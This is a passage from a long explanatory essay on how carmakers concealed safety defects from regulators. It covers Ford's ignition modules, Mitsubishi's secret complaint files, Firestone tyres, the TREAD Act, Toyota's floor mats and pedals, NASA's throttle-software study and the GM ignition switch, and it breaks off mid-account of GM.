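When Ford cars began stalling in the 1980s, NHTSA asked the company what was wrong with them, and Ford's answers have been disputed ever since. On 30 August 2000 a California judge accused Ford of concealing the cause of the stalling. Earlier that month, on the 9th, the tyre maker Firestone had recalled 14.4 million tyres of a type found mainly on Ford Explorers, and on the 22nd Mitsubishi Motors had admitted hiding customers' complaints from the Japanese government for more than 20 years. Congress passed a new reporting law that October.

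### The module on the distributor

The thick film ignition module, or TFI module, is an electronic unit that regulates the current to a car's spark plugs. Between 1983 and 1995 Ford mounted it on the distributor, close to the engine block, in 29 models and about 20 million vehicles. If the module got hotter than about 257 degrees Fahrenheit (125 Celsius), it could cut out, which stopped the plugs from firing and stalled the engine. The car lost speed without warning, and its power steering and brakes became less responsive.

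The Associated Press obtained many of Ford's papers on the module. Kravets (2001), in *Ford says ignition design safe, but lawsuits allege 11 deaths*, traced the design to a "program alert" of September 1981, in which Ford told engineers and managers that the module's new position would save $1.50 to $2 a vehicle. Ford also expected it to save fuel. In May 1988 the company sent its engineers a chart that gave 257 degrees as the absolute maximum and warned that exceeding it could cause "rapid catastrophic failure". Ford's own tests had found engines that ran hotter. According to CBS News, moving the module to a cooler spot would have cost an extra $4 a vehicle.

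The most detailed chronology of Ford's studies comes from a failed lawsuit that a shareholder, Norman Salsitz, brought against Ford's directors over the module. The *Order Granting "Motion to Dismiss the Amended Complaint"* (2002), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, sets out his allegations. A judge deciding such a motion assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the court did not test them.

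Salsitz alleged that engineers began warning about overheating in 1982 and that May listed the parts that could cause what they called "quits on road". In January 1984 Ford analysed its warranty claims and found that 56% of the modules would fail within five years or 50,000 miles, though Ford had meant them to last as long as the car. In March 1985 a policy committee that included some of the directors discussed the modules and concluded that stalling was not a safety issue. If it had decided otherwise, Ford would have had to report to NHTSA. In November 1986 Ford surveyed customers who had complained of stalling. For 29% of them, a module failure had stopped the engine while the car was moving.

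In October 1986 Ford's board heard that warranty repairs on the modules would cost about $150 million that year, an estimate that later rose to $200 million. A report to Ford's president the next month put the full cost of correcting the problem at about $200 million more than one year of those repairs. At that rate, a full correction would have paid for itself in about two years. The original saving, over all 20 million vehicles, was at most $40 million. Greed is therefore a poor explanation for why Ford left the module where it was.

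That November the board concluded that a recall was "not feasible" because Ford did not have enough replacement parts. In 1987 Ford recalled about 1.1 million cars from the 1984 and 1985 model years, whose engines it said ran hotter than the rest. It gave "unexpected warranty claims" as the reason for the recall. Ford kept mounting the module on the distributor until 1995.

### "If you don't ask the right question"

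NHTSA's spokesman counted three inquiries into stalling Fords between 1984 and 1987, while other accounts give four or five. The agency found no safety defect in any of them. Ford told investigators that it saw no common pattern or cause behind the complaints, and NHTSA closed one inquiry in October 1986 partly because of that assurance. According to Salsitz, Ford's board discussed the modules and their cost on October 9, 1986.

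The most quoted document in the case is a chart with the phrase "rapid catastrophic failure". It dates from 1988, so Ford cannot have hidden it from investigators who had finished by 1987. The warranty analysis of 1984 and the board papers of 1986 are much better evidence.

The California case began in 1996 as a class action for 3.5 million owners. CBS News' *Pattern Of Ford Cover-Ups?* quotes a preliminary ruling in which Judge Michael Ballachey summed up Ford's approach to NHTSA as "If you don't ask the right question, we don't have to answer". In October 2000 he confirmed his findings. HeraldNet's *Judge orders recall of up to 1.7 million Ford cars and trucks* quotes his conclusion that Ford had known "since at least 1982" that heat made modules on the distributor "inordinately prone to failure". He found that Ford had fraudulently concealed information it was obliged to give NHTSA. "It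 was not for Ford to decide what 'safety' meant," he added, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Court Orders Ford To Recall 1.8 Million Vehicles In California For Stalling*. He ordered a recall in California, the first by an American court in a case that NHTSA had not brought.

Ballachey also blamed a culture in which executives understood that reporting a design defect would ruin their careers. In CBS News' *Why Are Feds So Slow With Recalls?*, Tom Feaheny, a former Ford vice president for car engineering, said that since about 1980 Ford had kept reports of serious problems from its own engineers, fearing that they would devise a fix and give the government grounds for a recall. Feaheny was talking about Ford in general, and his account does not fit the modules well, since Salsitz's complaint described years of "heated dispute" about them among Ford's engineers and officials.

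Ford denied the allegations, saying that the modules lasted more than 100,000 miles on average and had never caused an accident. In Just Auto's *Ford Motor Company statement on Howard vs Ford ruling*, the company argued that government accident reports showed these cars were as safe as any others, and that NHTSA had reviewed the lawsuit's allegations and still saw no sign of a safety defect.

The evidence that stalling in Ford cars killed people is suggestive but thin. Kravets reviewed 802 lawsuits and excluded every accident that involved reckless driving or did not clearly involve a stall. That left 23, in which 11 people died and 31 were hurt. Ford had settled most of the suits without admitting liability. A study for one plaintiff found a 9% higher risk of a fatal crash in cars with the module, and Ballachey accepted the figure. A gap that small could also come from differences in the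 cars and drivers compared.

The case that Ford concealed information is stronger. Michael Brownlee, who had run NHTSA's defect investigations, said that if Ford had handed over the documents, "It is likely we would not have closed the case." Alan Kam, the agency's former top lawyer for defects, called it the largest cover-up by a carmaker he had ever seen, though plaintiffs had by then hired him as an expert witness.

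Ford's best defense comes from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which noted, in dismissing Salsitz's suit, that he had never specified when the board was, or should have been, certain that the module's position caused the stalling. He also had not alleged that the directors knew about the withheld documents, and the court presumed that dealing with NHTSA was management's job. But if Ford had a task force studying why the module failed in hot climates, as Salsitz alleged, an honest answer to NHTSA would have mentioned it, even if Ford was still unsure of the cause.

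Ford settled the California case in October 2001. According to CBS News' *Ford Settles Ignition Lawsuit*, Ford agreed to reimburse owners across the country for repairs but admitted nothing. The plaintiffs estimated the cost at up to $2.7 billion, which Ford's lawyer disputed without giving another figure. Ford did not recall the estimated 12 million vehicles with the module that were still on the road, and NHTSA could no longer order a recall because the legal time limit had run out on such old cars.

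### Mitsubishi's second file

Mitsubishi had kept the documents where inspectors would not see them, so it could not even argue, as Ford could, about what NHTSA had asked for.

Japanese law required a carmaker to report seriously dangerous defects to the Transport Ministry and repair them for free, and ministry inspectors visited about once a year. Just Auto (2000) reported that from 1977 Mitsubishi marked more than half its customer complaints with an "H", for *hikoukai*, or "secret", and kept them from the inspectors. Ministry officials said the practice could go back to 1969, the year Japan set up its recall system (The Japan Times, *Mitsubishi extends recall of faulty cars as scandal widens*, 2000).

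If a hidden complaint pointed to a real defect, Mitsubishi contacted owners through its dealers and fixed the cars without reporting anything. GM had done much the same with the brakes of the 1953 Buick, when no American law forbade it. According to The Japan Times' *MMC to be reprimanded for concealing vehicle defects* (2000), Mitsubishi reportedly believed that this dealt with complaints more promptly. That may well have been true for owners who had complained, but those whose parts had not yet failed could easily hear nothing about the defect.

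An insider's tip exposed the practice in 2000, and inspectors then found batches of complaints they had not seen before in a Mitsubishi locker room. The company's president, Katsuhiko Kawasoe, denied personal knowledge and resigned on 8 September. According to CBS News, Tatsuro Nakagami, the executive in charge of quality, told reporters he had known about the "H" file, which covered three or four potential recalls a year, but had not realised the policy was illegal. This is hard to believe of a head of quality, but less so if he had inherited the file from predecessors who treated it as routine. Soltani, in *Mitsubishi, September 8th*, puts the number of hidden complaints at more than 64,000.

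Mitsubishi came closer to falsifying records than Ford did. Its staff sorted the records in advance so that inspectors would believe they were seeing all of them when they were seeing only some, though no one is known to have rewritten a complaint.

The company's confession was also incomplete. In May 2004 its former truck and bus division, by then a separate company called Mitsubishi Fuso, admitted that it had concealed design flaws in large vehicles between 1996 and 2000. One was in the clutch housing, which could fail and damage a brake hose. The Japan Times' *New cover-up scandal rocks Mitsubishi* reported 70 accidents from this fault, including one in October 2002 in which a 39-year-old driver died when his truck hit a building. Another was in the wheel hubs, which could break and let a wheel come off. In January 2002 a wheel from a Mitsubishi truck killed a woman walking with her two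 young sons in Yokohama. Both deaths came more than a year after the company promised to reform. Also in 2004, Mitsubishi Motors found about 160,000 cars that it might have to recall because it had repaired safety defects in secret, according to Just Auto's *Mitsubishi discloses more defect covering up*.

Japanese courts convicted Kawasoe and several other former executives and managers of professional negligence over the two deaths and gave them suspended prison sentences. A lower court acquitted three former executives of making a false report about the hubs, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2008 and fined them.

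Mitsubishi's problems continued. The ministry later found new faults in how the company had handled recalls of 1.76 million vehicles between 2010 and 2012, and in 2016 the company admitted that it had falsified fuel economy tests for 625,000 vehicles, as Fortune (2016) reported.

### Firestone tyres on the Explorer

In a tread separation, the outer steel belt of a tyre peels away from the inner one, taking the tread with it. If this happens at high speed, the driver can lose control, and a tall vehicle such as the Ford Explorer may roll over. Ford had fitted the Explorer with Firestone tyres since it introduced the model in 1990.

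Ford and Firestone each had part of the evidence. Carmakers do not provide a warranty on tyres, so claims for failed tyres went to Firestone. The consumer group Public Citizen has listed internal Firestone papers, including a January 1997 analysis of the 1996 claims and a 1999 memo on tyres returned for belt separation, by region. Senator John McCain cited a newspaper's account of another Firestone document, from mid-1998, that recorded a dramatic rise in claims on one of the tyres Firestone later recalled.

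Ford had heard about tyre failures abroad. Salsitz alleged that drivers in Saudi Arabia and Venezuela began to complain in 1992, and that in October 1998 Ford sent failed tyres from Venezuela to Firestone for analysis. In August 1999 Ford began to replace tyres on Explorers in Saudi Arabia, calling this a "customer notification enhancement action", and it eventually did the same in 16 countries. It did not tell NHTSA. A Ford vice president later said the company had seen no need to, because the replacements dealt with unusual roads and weather. Salsitz also alleged that Firestone had asked Ford to keep quiet because it feared US regulators.

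NHTSA itself received only 46 reports of failures of the tyres between 1991 and 1999, a period in which Firestone sold about 47 million of them, according to *Firestone Tire Recall*, a report for Congress (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001). According to Salsitz's complaint, a researcher at the insurer State Farm told NHTSA in July 1998 about 21 cases he had studied. The agency opened no investigation. On 7 February 2000 the Houston television station KHOU broadcast a report on fatal crashes involving the tyres. The publicity brought in many more complaints, and NHTSA opened a formal investigation on 2 May.

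Firestone gave Ford its claims data in July. According to an Auburn University case study, Ford found that 81% of the 2,498 complaints concerned 15-inch tyres of a single size. Of the about 1,700 complaints that mentioned tread separation, 84% involved Explorers or three other Ford models. By 5 August the two companies were meeting to discuss the results, and four days later Firestone announced the recall. The pattern was easy to find once someone put the data together, and Firestone could have looked for it years earlier.

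Jacques Nasser, Ford's chief executive, told Congress that Ford "did not know there was a defect with the tire" until it received Firestone's data. Firestone told Congress that its usual measures of tyre performance had shown nothing wrong and that only the analysis of claims had revealed the problem. McCain found it increasingly hard to believe that neither company had known. In a deposition the following year, which Salsitz quoted, Nasser accepted that Ford had known by May 1999 of deaths, tyre separations and rollovers abroad in Explorers with the same kind of tyres that it sold in the United States. His two statements are just about compatible, since a company can know of deaths abroad without having decided that a tyre is defective. But when GM made a similar distinction over its X-cars, the court refused to let a carmaker escape its duty that way.

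Ford and Firestone then blamed each other's product. Firestone pointed to a combination of the tyre's design, low inflation pressure and production at its plant in Decatur, Illinois, and later insisted that the Explorer was partly at fault. Ford said the tyres were entirely at fault, and that the Explorer's fatality rate was 17% lower than that of other sport utility vehicles. Salsitz alleged that Ford had recommended low tyre pressures partly to make up for the Explorer's high centre of gravity, knowing that low pressure would heat the tyres. In 2001 Ford set out to replace another 13 million tyres, at a cost of $3 billion. In an initial decision that October, NHTSA concluded that more Firestone tyres were defective than the company had recalled.

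By January 2001 the agency had received reports of 148 deaths, and by October it attributed at least 271 to the tyres. These totals are based largely on complaints, some of which may have been duplicates.

### What the TREAD Act requires

The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act became law on 1 November 2000, twelve weeks after the Firestone recall. The congressional report on the bill cited "serious deficiencies" in the government's ability to detect defects. NHTSA wrote the detailed rules, *49 CFR Part 579*, in 2002.

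Most of the reporting the law requires is early warning reporting. Every quarter, large carmakers send NHTSA counts of claims and notices about deaths and injuries, property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims, and field reports from staff and dealers. They break the counts down by model, model year and the part involved, such as the brakes or steering. They also report how many vehicles they have built, so that NHTSA can work out failure rates and compare models. Makers originally had 30 days after the end of each quarter to report, and NHTSA extended the deadline to 60 days in 2004. Tyre makers report a shorter list, and the smallest companies report mainly deaths. A high count gives NHTSA a reason to ask for the underlying records, but it does not prove a defect.

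A second duty, set out in NHTSA's *Foreign Recalls and Campaigns*, applies to a company that decides on a safety recall or "other foreign safety campaign" abroad. The company must tell the agency within five working days if it sells the same or a substantially similar product in the United States. Manufacturers must also send NHTSA copies of their bulletins to dealers and owners, and of the "customer satisfaction campaigns" in which they sometimes fix a fault without calling it a recall.

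The Act also raised the maximum civil penalty from less than $1 million to $15 million, and created a crime that can carry up to 15 years in prison. Under the U.S. Code, a person commits this crime only by breaking the general law against lying to the federal government or concealing facts from it, in connection with the reporting duties. The person must also specifically intend to mislead the government about a defect that has already killed or seriously injured someone.

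The law's safe harbour protects a person from punishment if he or she did not know, at the time, that the violation would lead to a death or serious injury, and corrects the report within a reasonable time. NHTSA's rule, published in the Federal Register (2001), defines a reasonable time as thirty days. This gives an employee who discovers a false report a reason to correct it quickly, but no protection to one who discovers it a year later.

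Congress wrote the Act with Firestone in mind, and it fits that case best. Ford would now have to report the Saudi replacements, whatever it called them, unless it could maintain that they had nothing to do with safety. NHTSA now gets Firestone's claims figures directly, so it no longer depends on Firestone to share them with Ford. The major tyre makers began sending such figures in December 2003. Within months, according to a Department of Transportation document, the figures had helped bring about a recall of some of Firestone's Steeltex tyres.

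The Act would have helped less with Ford's modules. Warranty claims on the part topped 40% in some years, and NHTSA would now see an anomaly that large without having to ask the right question. But the quarterly reports would have shown only that the part failed, because they don't include the tests and task force papers that explained why. The Act also did not settle Ford's main argument, that a stalled engine is not a safety matter. A prosecution under the new crime would not have been easy either, since the government would have had to prove that the stalling had caused a death or serious injury and that a particular person had meant to mislead it.

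The TREAD Act offers little protection against a company that hides complaints as Mitsubishi did, because it relies on carmakers to count their own. A company that keeps two sets of files can leave one out of the count, and NHTSA later found that several carmakers had under-reported for years. Copies of dealer bulletins might reveal a secret repair, but only if someone puts the instructions in writing. An insider exposed Mitsubishi, but the Act offered insiders no reward for coming forward.

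The reports are also useful only if NHTSA's staff notice what is in them. GM sent the agency figures on the Chevrolet Cobalt for years before it recalled the car over its ignition switch.

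## Toyota and unintended acceleration, 2007 to 2014

Toyota was already sending NHTSA the quarterly figures required by the TREAD Act when owners of its new Lexus ES350 began to report cars that would not slow down. The agency opened an investigation in March 2007 based on five owners' complaints. It uses the term "unintended acceleration" for any acceleration that the driver did not purposely cause. Toyota has since admitted misleading the public and the regulator about two mechanical causes, floor mats that trapped the accelerator and pedals that stuck. Many critics also blamed the electronics that open the throttle. Toyota denied this, and nobody has established it.

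### How a mat or a pedal can hold the throttle open

A rubber all-weather mat that had slid forward, or been laid on top of another mat, could trap the accelerator when a driver pressed it hard, for example to overtake. The pedal then stayed down after the driver's foot came off. The risk was greater in models whose pedal reached the floor, or nearly did, when fully pressed. According to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), a car with a trapped pedal is hard to stop because pumping the brake with the throttle wide open uses up the vacuum that boosts the brakes, and miles of hard braking overheat the pads. Some drivers also did not know how to switch off a car that had a start button instead of a key.

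The sticking pedals came from CTS Corporation, an Indiana supplier. Friction in a plastic part could leave the pedal partly pressed or make it slow to return, usually at moderate power. By early 2011 NHTSA had identified only one owner's complaint that it believed involved a sticky pedal, though there may have been others. Toyota still tried harder to hide this fault than the one with the floor mats, which had killed people.

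### The models left out of the mat recall

In 2014, Toyota accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* as true and promised not to contradict it. According to the document, a quality-engineering department in Japan with a branch in California decided on recalls.

In 2007 Toyota told NHTSA that no vehicle needed a recall, while its own investigators were finding that most of the models the agency suspected had features that made a floor mat more likely to trap the accelerator, such as no gap between the pressed pedal and the floor. Toyota did not share these results, and in September it agreed to recall 55,000 mats without changing the cars. In an internal email, Toyota staff celebrated saving more than $100 million in "unnecessary costs". Soon afterwards its engineers set a minimum gap of 10 millimetres, but the company applied the new guideline only when it fully redesigned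 a model, which it did every three to five years.

On 28 August 2009 a family of four died in a crash near San Diego in a Lexus ES350 that a dealer had lent them. The dealer had fitted a floor mat made for a larger Lexus, and it trapped the accelerator at full throttle. Three days earlier the mat had also trapped the accelerator while another customer was driving the car, but he had managed to free it.

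NHTSA now asked Toyota to recall eight models, which the agency had picked mainly from complaints in its own files. It also asked whether Toyota had a measure for deciding which vehicles to include. Toyota did not answer at the time, though it had the measurements. The Corolla, one of its best-selling cars, and the Venza had no gap, and an internal document classed 10 millimetres or less as "high risk". A California engineer ranked the Corolla among the three worst vehicles tested. When Toyota filed its recall on 5 October, it listed only the agency's eight models, leaving out the Corolla, the Venza and the Highlander.

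In late November the quality group told engineers not to improve the design of any other model for North America unless it was already due for a full redesign. The group explained that a change might lead the authorities and customers to think Toyota had admitted a defect.

### The cancelled pedal change

Toyota had learned of the sticky pedals through reports from Europe in 2008 and early 2009, which described "uncontrolled acceleration". Its quality engineers concluded, at least preliminarily, that the sticking was a safety-related defect. In the spring of 2009 Toyota told CTS to change the pedals for new European cars, and planned the same change in the United States for the autumn.

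American reports about a Camry and a Matrix arrived in August. Around the day of the San Diego crash, the California branch sent Japan a memo calling the Matrix problem "critical". In September an employee of Toyota's US sales company listed 39 more warranty cases that he thought might involve sticking pedals, and the list marked the problem as top priority. On 17 September Toyota reproduced the fault in a pedal from an American car. If the test is "should have known", the five-day period had probably begun by then.

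On 5 October Toyota sent CTS the first instruction to change the American pedals. It was urgent, and it required a new part number and the scrapping of old stock. About two weeks later engineers and the leaders of the quality group cancelled it. They had staff pass the news to the factories by word of mouth, told them to write nothing down and sent CTS no written notice. Toyota has admitted that it did this to prevent NHTSA from learning about the problem. Toyota kept fitting the old pedals to new cars.

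In November the group decided to tell NHTSA about a few recent field reports, including three on Corollas, and to say that the investigation had just begun. It withheld the European history, the August cars, the list of 39 cases and the cancelled change. In December Toyota reissued the instruction as a "minor" change, with no new part number, so that NHTSA would not detect it. The instruction let the factories use up the defective pedals first. The group also refused to let the sales company send dealers a bulletin about the repair, a copy of which Toyota would have had to give NHTSA.

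On the day Toyota reissued the instruction, its US sales company said on its website that Toyota was "highly confident that we have addressed the root cause of unwanted acceleration". By early January 2010 a news outlet was preparing a story about an Avalon in New Jersey whose accelerator had apparently stuck three times. On 16 January Toyota finally told NHTSA about the design changes.

Even then, Toyota gave a false history in a presentation three days later, claiming to have reproduced the fault in December and begun arranging the American design change in January. An employee who had attended the presentation then read the European reports and reportedly exclaimed, "Idiots! Someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told." On 21 January Toyota recalled about 2.3 million vehicles over the pedals. The same day, NHTSA mentioned new complaints about the Corolla and other models, and Toyota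 immediately agreed to add the three missing models to the mat recall. One leader of the quality group argued internally that if Toyota inspected the cars first and reported a problem, NHTSA would ask why the company had not done so before.

Toyota told the public and Congress that it had first learned of sticky pedals in the United States in October 2009, but documents it had given Congress showed otherwise. In February 2010 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recalls had come too late, and on 25 March Toyota submitted a timeline that included the August cars.

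American technicians had passed the warning, as they should have, to the people in Japan who could order a recall. Those people delayed disclosure, and by January 2010 Toyota was giving the regulator a chronology with falsified dates.

### The penalty and the monitor

The U.S. Department of Justice charged Toyota with one count of wire fraud but agreed to defer prosecution for three years (*Toyota Motor Corporation*, 2014). Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion, well under 1% of its automotive revenue for the year to March 2010. GM signed a similar agreement in 2015.

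Toyota also had to pay for an independent monitor to review whether its safety statements were accurate, whether information about American accidents reached its engineers, and whether its field reports met the TREAD Act rules. Employees could contact the monitor anonymously. But the monitor could not judge whether Toyota's decisions about defects were correct, and had authority only over Toyota's activities in the United States. For documents in Japan, the company promised only its "best efforts". The monitor's powers were therefore weakest in Japan, where the concealment had taken place and where the people who cancelled the pedal change had worked.

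Judge William Pauley accepted the deal but called Toyota's conduct a "reprehensible picture of corporate misconduct", the Associated Press (2014) reported. He urged prosecutors to keep pursuing the individuals responsible. The deal protected only the company and its subsidiaries.

### What NASA looked for

In the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the cable between the Camry's accelerator and throttle with an electronic system. Sensors on the pedal sent signals to a computer, which controlled how far a motor opened the throttle. Owners soon suspected this system of causing unintended acceleration, and NHTSA investigated it in 2004 without finding a defect. After witnesses at congressional hearings blamed the electronics, NHTSA asked NASA in March 2010 to study them.

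NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) concentrated on the 2005 Camry. NASA engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code, built bench simulators and tested six cars bought from owners who had complained. They found two ways the electronics might in theory open the throttle wide without leaving a fault code.

One possible electronic cause of unintended acceleration required two electrical faults in the pedal sensors, each within a narrow range of resistance and in the right order. NASA found something like one of these faults in a pedal from a car whose driver had complained. A "tin whisker", a fine metal crystal, had connected the two sensor signals. The car responded jerkily, but the throttle closed when the driver released the pedal. If pairs of such faults were causing unintended acceleration, many more cars should have had near misses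 that stored fault codes, but the warranty records showed no such pattern.

The other possibility was a software malfunction in the main processor that opened the throttle, kept the engine running properly and escaped the monitoring system. NASA found no path in the code that would cause this. It added that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing can show that such complex software has no errors. NHTSA's summary was less careful. It says that NASA found no flaws in the code that would cause unintended acceleration, although NASA had limited that finding to the tools it used.

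Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to check how the two agencies reached their conclusions. WardsAuto quoted an activist who still blamed electromagnetic interference. NASA had exposed the six cars to interference well above certification levels. Some of their engines had slowed or stalled, but none had raced.

In 2010 NHTSA inspected 58 crashes, 40 of which involved unintended acceleration and had usable data from the car's event recorder. In one, a floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. In the other 39, the agency thought the driver had most likely pressed the wrong pedal, or both pedals, and in 29 of those the recorder showed no braking. A faulty sensor might conceivably register as a foot on the accelerator, but it would not explain why the brake-light switch never came on.

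By the end of 2010, NHTSA had received complaints about 75 fatal incidents, in which 93 people died. It had traced two fatal crashes to a fault in the vehicle, both involving floor mats. One was the San Diego crash, which was among the 75. Nobody had filed a complaint about the other. In 22 of the 75 incidents, the vehicle did not have an electronic throttle.

### The software evidence in *Bookout*

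In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma when her 2005 Camry sped out of control and crashed, killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The case came to trial in October 2013. Toyota had won three earlier jury verdicts, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013), none of those plaintiffs had alleged the software defect at issue in the Bookout case.

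The plaintiffs' main software witness, Michael Barr, had spent more than 20 months studying Toyota's code in a guarded room. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) published long extracts from his testimony. The engine computer divided its work into "tasks". One of these, which the court called Task X, controlled the throttle and ran many of the failsafes. Barr argued that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop Task X, so the car could lose throttle control and much of its protection at the same time. He also said that the program meant to detect a stopped task could not do so.

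Barr also testified that the 2005 Camry had no error correction in its memory and that Toyota had told NASA by email that it did. NASA's report lists error correction among the system's protections. If Barr was right, NASA based part of its reassurance on a false statement by Toyota. He also said that NASA had not seen all the code, but NASA wrote that its access was unrestricted.

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised how Toyota had written the software. It had more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of the program can change; the academic ideal is zero. This is good evidence of poor engineering, but it cannot show what happened in any particular incident.

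There was little other evidence of what had opened the throttle. The recorder in a 2005 Camry did not keep data from before a crash. Bookout had pulled the parking brake and left a skid mark 150 feet long, which her lawyer thought had swayed the jury. The mark supports her account that she was trying to stop, but it does not show whether the cause was software, a mat or a misplaced foot. In *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant thought that Barr had established defects in the code and that Toyota's only answer was that those defects had not been active in this crash.

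The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* for Bookout's claims records that the jury found for her on product liability and decided that Toyota had acted in reckless disregard of her rights. It did not find malice, and it rejected her claim of deceit. Toyota settled within hours, before the jurors could set punitive damages.

Barr later wrote in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) that his team had found what NASA had looked for and missed. He had identified a way for the throttle to open, and he was right that NASA never ruled out software. But NASA had also asked whether such a failure was realistic in ordinary use, and on that question Barr offered only his opinion that it was the likelier cause of one crash. Nobody has observed the electronics opening the throttle wide in a customer's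 Toyota. Electronic failure is a poor explanation for most of the complaints, though a rare failure that left no trace could still account for a few.

### Distrust as evidence

Toyota's recall of the sticky pedals in January 2010 showed that its assurance about the "root cause" had been wrong, and documents soon showed that the company had known this when it gave the assurance. This probably made people more willing to believe that Toyota was hiding an electronic fault as well. The timing of complaints is consistent with that explanation, since 43% of the Toyota complaints that NHTSA studied from the previous decade arrived in February and March 2010. But the hearings took place in the same months, and the agency found that publicity of any kind brought in complaints, many about old incidents. People had also suspected the electronics for years before there was any proof of concealment.

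Toyota had misled the public about the pedals, so people had good reason to give its denials about the electronics no weight. But evidence of an electronic fault still had to come from the cars, the code or the company's files. In September 2009, just before Toyota cancelled the pedal change, a manager in California gave executives a list of the confirmed types of runaway in North America: mats, faulty pedal material, and drivers pressing both pedals at once. NHTSA later examined tens of thousands of Toyota's documents and found no other cause. Toyota could have overlooked a fault in its own software, but these documents make it unlikely that it knew of one and hid it.

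## The GM ignition switch, 2001 to 2014

GM staff in different offices had the facts about a dangerous ignition switch for about ten years, but for most of that time nobody put them together. Toyota's quality managers, by contrast, had the main facts about the sticky pedals within months. GM sold the switch in the Saturn Ion from 2002, the Chevrolet Cobalt from 2004 and several other small cars, and did not recall any of them over the switch until 2014.

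The fullest official account is the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). GM has admitted that the statement is true. It identifies employees only by their jobs. Most of their names became public through an inquiry that GM commissioned in 2014 from Anton Valukas, the chairman of a law firm that already worked for the company.

### How a nudge to the key could disable the airbags

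With the key in the Run position, the engine and all the electrical systems have power. In the Accessory position, one step back, the engine is off but the radio still works. A spring inside the switch holds the key in Run by pushing a small plunger into a notch, called a detent, and the driver has to force the plunger out to turn the key. If the plunger is too short or the spring too weak, the key turns too easily.

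GM's specification called for a torque, or twisting force, of 15 to 25 newton centimetres (N-cm) to turn the key out of Run. According to Gardner Web's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn’t Meet Specs*, the supplier, Delphi, told congressional investigators that most of the original switches it tested required less than 10 N-cm.

Slides that General Motors (2014) prepared for its recall committee show how the torque shortfall affected the switch on the road. To turn the switch by its weight alone, a key ring would have to weigh about 3 pounds at 15 N-cm, but only about 2 pounds at 10 N-cm. A fob and three keys weigh only a fifth of a pound, but when GM drove a test car over a deep pothole at 25 mph, the jolt reached 13 times the force of gravity. For an instant, that ring would have pulled on the switch like a weight of 2.66 pounds, which is more than enough to turn a switch at 10 N-cm and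 slightly too little to turn one at 15. The comparison is rough, because the jolt is very brief and GM measured it in a Cadillac, but it suggests that a switch meeting the specification would have stayed in position with an ordinary set of keys.

The driver's knee could also knock the key. GM measured the space between knee and key in 15 models, and ten had less room than the Cobalt, so a cramped driving position does not explain the problem. The key's shape made the problem worse because its head had a slot instead of a round hole, which let the key ring slide to one end and pull with more leverage.

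When the key slipped into Accessory, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The driver could still steer and stop, but with much more effort. The module that fires the airbags also lost power. In the typical fatal case, a car ran off the road, a bump or a knee moved the key, and the car hit a tree with its airbags switched off.

### "The switch from hell"

In the late 1990s, GM patented a new ignition switch that it intended to be cheaper, more reliable and less likely to catch fire, CBS News reported. Customers had also complained that the older switches felt cheap and were hard to turn, according to the Toledo Blade's *GM redesigned ignition switch to give small cars European feel* (2014). Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, later testified that he had set out to make it easier to turn, the Sentinel-Tribune reported.

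DeGiorgio finished the specification by March 2001 and sent it to Delphi. That year a GM report on pre-production Ions noted "low detent plunger force" in the switch. General Motors (2014) wrote to NHTSA that, according to the same report, a design change had solved the problem. But Lincoln Daily News (2014) reported that many switches fell below the required torque in Delphi's tests in December 2001, and Fortune (2014) reported that every set of samples failed in January 2002.

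In February a Delphi engineer told DeGiorgio that the torque was as low as 9.5 N-cm. The engineer warned that a fix could crack parts of the switch, wear out the detent early and impair the electrical functions, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. DeGiorgio had already had a great deal of trouble with the electrics and did not want to put them at risk or delay production. He told Delphi to "maintain present course" in an email signed "Ray (tired of the switch from hell) DeGiorgio". In March he recommended the same switch for the Cobalt. GM approved the part in May, and the first Ion left the factory in August.

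Just Auto reported that torque was only one of about 60 specifications for the switch. An engineer worried about electrical failures may have seen a key that turned too easily as a minor fault. No one has produced evidence that DeGiorgio thought in 2002 that the fault could kill anyone, so on that evidence the hazard was unrecognised. But Valukas found that he told nobody else at GM that the switch was below specification, which later investigators badly needed to know.

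Before GM sold its first Ion, one employee knew that the ignition key turned too easily, and by 2001 others understood that turning it out of Run would cut power to the airbag module.

### How GM came to treat stalling as an inconvenience

Complaints began almost immediately. In 2003 an Ion stalled while a service technician was driving it. The technician concluded that the weight of the owner's keys had worn out the switch and replaced it, and GM closed the report. Gulf Times reported that in October 2004 Gary Altman, the engineering manager for the Cobalt and the Ion, bumped the key of a new Cobalt with his knee and the engine stopped.

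GM opened an engineering inquiry in November. One of the committees that considered possible changes had members from many parts of vehicle engineering. According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), GM had chosen them because they should have been able to tell whether a fault in one system would affect another. None of them pointed out that a car's airbags don't work when the ignition is in Accessory.

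On 1 March 2005 engineers showed this committee two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. The Albert Lea Tribune's *Congress* (2014) reports that an engineer had advised against changing it because it was "very fragile". GM closed the inquiry that month without changing anything. The engineers had concluded that each remedy would cost too much, take too long and still not fully prevent the key from turning, and that none was "an acceptable business case".

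The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance on the road thought that a sudden loss of power steering and brakes was a potential safety problem and that GM should fix it whatever the cost. But his colleagues thought a driver could still control the car and restart it in neutral.

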